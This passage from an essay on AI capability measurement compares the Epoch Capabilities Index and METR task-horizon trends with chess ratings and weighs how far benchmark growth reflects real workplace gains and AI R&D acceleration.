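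A model's ECI score depends on the comparison set as much as a chess rating does. The score can change when Epoch adds a benchmark that the model never took, because the new results alter the estimated difficulty of other benchmarks. Epoch also says it may revise the two anchor values. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a commenter asked how the index would work once today's benchmarks become too easy, and suggested extending it to models from before 2023 as a test. This would use older benchmarks that models have already mastered, and would show whether the scale stays consistent when new benchmarks replace old ones.

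Chess has fixed rules that determine who has won, and perfect play is an upper limit, whereas general capability has neither a complete set of rules nor a known form of perfect play. Even on a single benchmark, the maximum score may be out of reach if some questions are faulty. If 2 per cent of the tasks at every length are broken, no model can succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, so no model has a 99 per cent horizon. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon, partly because broken tasks would affect it so strongly.

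Unlike an opponent, a task also does not adapt to the model. A chess champion can look for a program's weaknesses during a match, as Kasparov did, but a benchmark presents the same questions however the model answers. A high score is therefore no better evidence of resistance to a determined adversary than KataGo's rating was.

A single number may not describe even the results on fixed tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. It proposes giving each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. It also cites an Epoch analysis that found a second dimension even among AI models. On a one-dimensional scale, a model can gain several points by improving at mathematics and coding while remaining poor at work that few benchmarks cover.

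### How far to trust the trends

The strongest evidence for the trends is that different methods roughly agree. At 14 ECI points a year and 5 points per doubling of the horizon, the horizon should double every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original graph. The test is not fully independent, because the two measures share some models and Epoch derived the 5-point conversion by comparing the measures. But the ECI growth rate is based partly on many models released after that comparison, and the relation has held reasonably well.

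METR also reports that task horizons have grown exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differ greatly, and that the trends are similar at 50 and 80 per cent reliability. In its original study, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise to infinity at a finite date. The November results add some evidence from longer tasks that were not part of the earlier trend.

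None of this shows that the measured ability carries over to ordinary work. Naam compares the horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their employees' use of AI. The AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

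Part of this gap comes from differences in expertise. According to Naam, METR's timings reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. Even after a full tenfold correction, the estimates are three or four times too long. The company data and METR's tests are in effect separate rating pools, each with its own anchor, so a constant difference between them would not by itself show that the growth rate is wrong.

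Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This finding is more serious than his first, because a different anchor cannot explain a difference in growth. The benchmark scale could be stretched, as the Swedish chess list probably was. Employees may also have given better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. However, four months is a short period, in which the trend predicts only about one doubling.

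A rise in the growth rate is also hard to interpret. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR thought that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This disagreement resembles the old dispute over hardware and software in chess, but outsiders have less evidence about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

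Chess researchers could settle some of their disputes by running old programs on new computers. A company could run a comparable test by choosing a fixed set of real internal tasks, recording how long specialists take to do them, and giving the same tasks to each new model. If the horizon on those tasks also doubled every four months, the slower growth in OpenAI's figures would probably come from employees changing what they ask for. If it did not, the benchmark trend would overstate progress in the work that matters most to the forecasts.
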